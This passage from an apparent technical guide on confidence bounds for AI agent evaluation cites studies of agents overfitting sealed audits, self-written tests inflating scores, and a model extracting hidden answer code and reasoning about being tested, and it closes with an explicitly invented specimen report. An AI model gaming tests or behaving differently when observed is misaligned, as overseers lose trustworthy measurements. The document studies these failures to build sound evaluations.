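The gap could easily be due to chance, but the reused score could also be about 3 points too high. Comparing two sets of this size isn't a reliable way to detect a moderate winner's curse, so a small gap doesn't justify combining them. The confidence bound should use only the 931.

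If the sealed episodes happen to be harder, the gap will be too large. To reduce this error, the team can run the initial version on both sets and compare the improvement on each instead of the final scores, as Sun and colleagues do with their optimism gap.

The comparison is also harder to interpret when the second set comes from a different benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent whose accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks used to evolve it. The resulting agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Overfitting may explain part of the difference, but the tasks were also of different kinds.

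Once developers use the result from a sealed set of episodes to guide further training, they need new episodes for the next confidence claim, because the next version of the policy depends on that result. This is true even if they learned only that the policy narrowly failed.

### Evidence on sealed audits and self-written tests

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measured what happens when an agent keeps seeing scores from the same test set. An attacker queried a panel of 200 examples 8,000 times, receiving only a score each time, which was a prediction loss capped at about 4.6. Improvement on the panel exceeded improvement on fresh data by 3.24 on average, and by more than the permitted margin of 1.64 in all 20 trials. When the attacker received a score only once, the excess was zero.

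The margin of 1.64 matches their formula for 8,000 models fixed in advance, so counting the queries was not enough to correct for adaptive dependence, just as in the majority-vote attack. Rounding the scores also reduced the excess to zero, but that may be specific to this attack, since the majority-vote attack still works with moderately rounded scores.

Mittal and Gupta also prove a bound for agents whose reward is the decrease in loss on a fixed panel. If increases in loss count as negative rewards, the rewards add up to the starting loss minus the final loss, so an agent can't earn more by forgetting and relearning. The total can exceed the true improvement by at most twice the largest gap between panel loss and true loss among all models the agent could reach. This bound is too loose to be useful for a model that can memorise the panel. When they trained directly on a panel of 24 examples,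 the panel loss fell by 2.39 while the true loss rose by 1.50.

Agents that write their own tests can go wrong even without seeing any hidden data. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models rewrite programs that played five Atari games, along with the tests for those programs. After ten rounds, all 35 programs, one for each model and game, had self-assigned scores of at least 0.70 out of 1, but 15 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation. Part of the gap may be because the hidden evaluation also changed the game dynamics, for example by making actions repeat unpredictably.

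Their remedy, SEAL, compares each candidate with the incumbent on a hidden audit and returns only "accept" or "reject". A separate set of episodes, which never affects these decisions, measures final performance. On the game Breakout, SEAL had a higher average score than an unprotected loop for all six models tested. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average scores were:

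| Rule | Final score on Breakout |
|---|---|
| Accept every candidate | 7.7 |
| Agent's own tests decide, old version kept after a rejection | 13.9 |
| SEAL | 15.4 |

Most of the gain in this comparison therefore seems to come from being able to keep the old version. Revealing the audit scores led to worse results for five of the six models in the main experiment. This is only weak evidence for keeping the scores secret, because each model had three runs and the results differed widely between runs.

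SEAL has no stated error level and accepts candidates that score slightly below the incumbent, so it isn't a confidence bound. In one run, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 with an accepted change, while the score on the separate final-evaluation episodes fell from 17.6 to 13.8. Guo and colleagues could see this only because they had not used those episodes to decide which changes to accept.

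### What a valid bound leaves out

A confidence bound accounts for sampling error, the difference between the score on a finite set of episodes and the expected score over the whole population. It doesn't account for measurement error, the difference between that expected score and the quantity the developers care about. Running more episodes reduces sampling error but not measurement error.

Suppose a policy really succeeds in 88% of episodes, but the automatic scorer wrongly passes 30% of its failures. Its expected score is

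0.88 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 91.6%.

With 1,000 episodes, the policy reaches the pass mark of 916 about half the time. With 100,000 episodes, it would almost always pass a test against the 90% bar, even though it falls short.

An independent test set doesn't help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the one used in training. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while accuracy against hidden answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. Human review of a random sample of episodes, like the scorer check in Lonkar's scheme, can measure the grader's error rate.

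The scorer or environment can also change after the test. When Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, rebuilding the software images changed 16 verdicts, or 0.83%. The same agent still ranked first because it had a 13-task lead. At a similar rate, about eight episodes in the running example would change, reducing 920 successes to 912 if all eight went from success to failure. If a scorer changes during training, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the same frozen versions with both the old and new scorers. This makes the scores comparable, but you still need an independent reference to establish which scorer is right.

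The treatment of cheating can matter more than sampling error. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. In some tasks the model exploited flaws in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

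| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for the first rule contains neither of the other two estimates, because it covers uncertainty only under that rule. METR normally counts cheating as failure but did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but readers of any test result should know whether someone could have blocked its publication.

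METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. A policy that recognises a test may behave differently in use, and a sealed set can't rule this out if its episodes look like tests. The bound would then be valid only under test conditions. Developers can check for this by monitoring the policy in use or by making test episodes resemble ordinary work, but a model that has learned to hide its behaviour could pass both checks.

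### A specimen report for the running example

The figures below are invented. The team splits δ = 0.05 equally between the sealed test and a check of the automatic scorer. The true success rate is at least the expected score times the share of scored successes that are genuine, so multiplying the lower bounds on these two quantities gives a lower bound on the true success rate.

| Item | Entry |
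|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the frozen policy truly succeeds in at least 90.2% of episodes under the test conditions. The bar is 90%. |
| Versions tested | 100, all from one training run. |
| Restarts and dropped runs | One restart from a saved checkpoint after a hardware fault. No dropped runs. |
| Feedback | The learner and developers saw all results from 1,000 reused episodes and none from the sealed set. |
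| Choice of checkpoint | Highest score on the reused episodes, 943 out of 1,000. |
| Independent observation | One episode, with a newly drawn task and a reset simulator. |
| Sealed test | 1,000 episodes, used once after the team froze the policy and rules. 931 successes, with four crashes counted as failures. |
| Bound on the expected score | At least 91.3%, by the exact binomial method at error level 0.025. |
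| Scorer check | Reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen successes and found no scoring errors or cheating. At most 1.2% of scored successes are false, at error level 0.025. |
| Combined bound | 0.913 × 0.988 = 0.902. |
| Gap between reused and sealed scores | 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. |
| Rehearsals | 59 with random answer keys and no false acceptances. The bound on the final policy doesn't depend on them. |
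| Outside the claim | Other training runs, later changes to the tasks or simulator, and different behaviour outside tests. |
| Sealed set after the test | Released to the developers for debugging. The next claim requires new episodes. |
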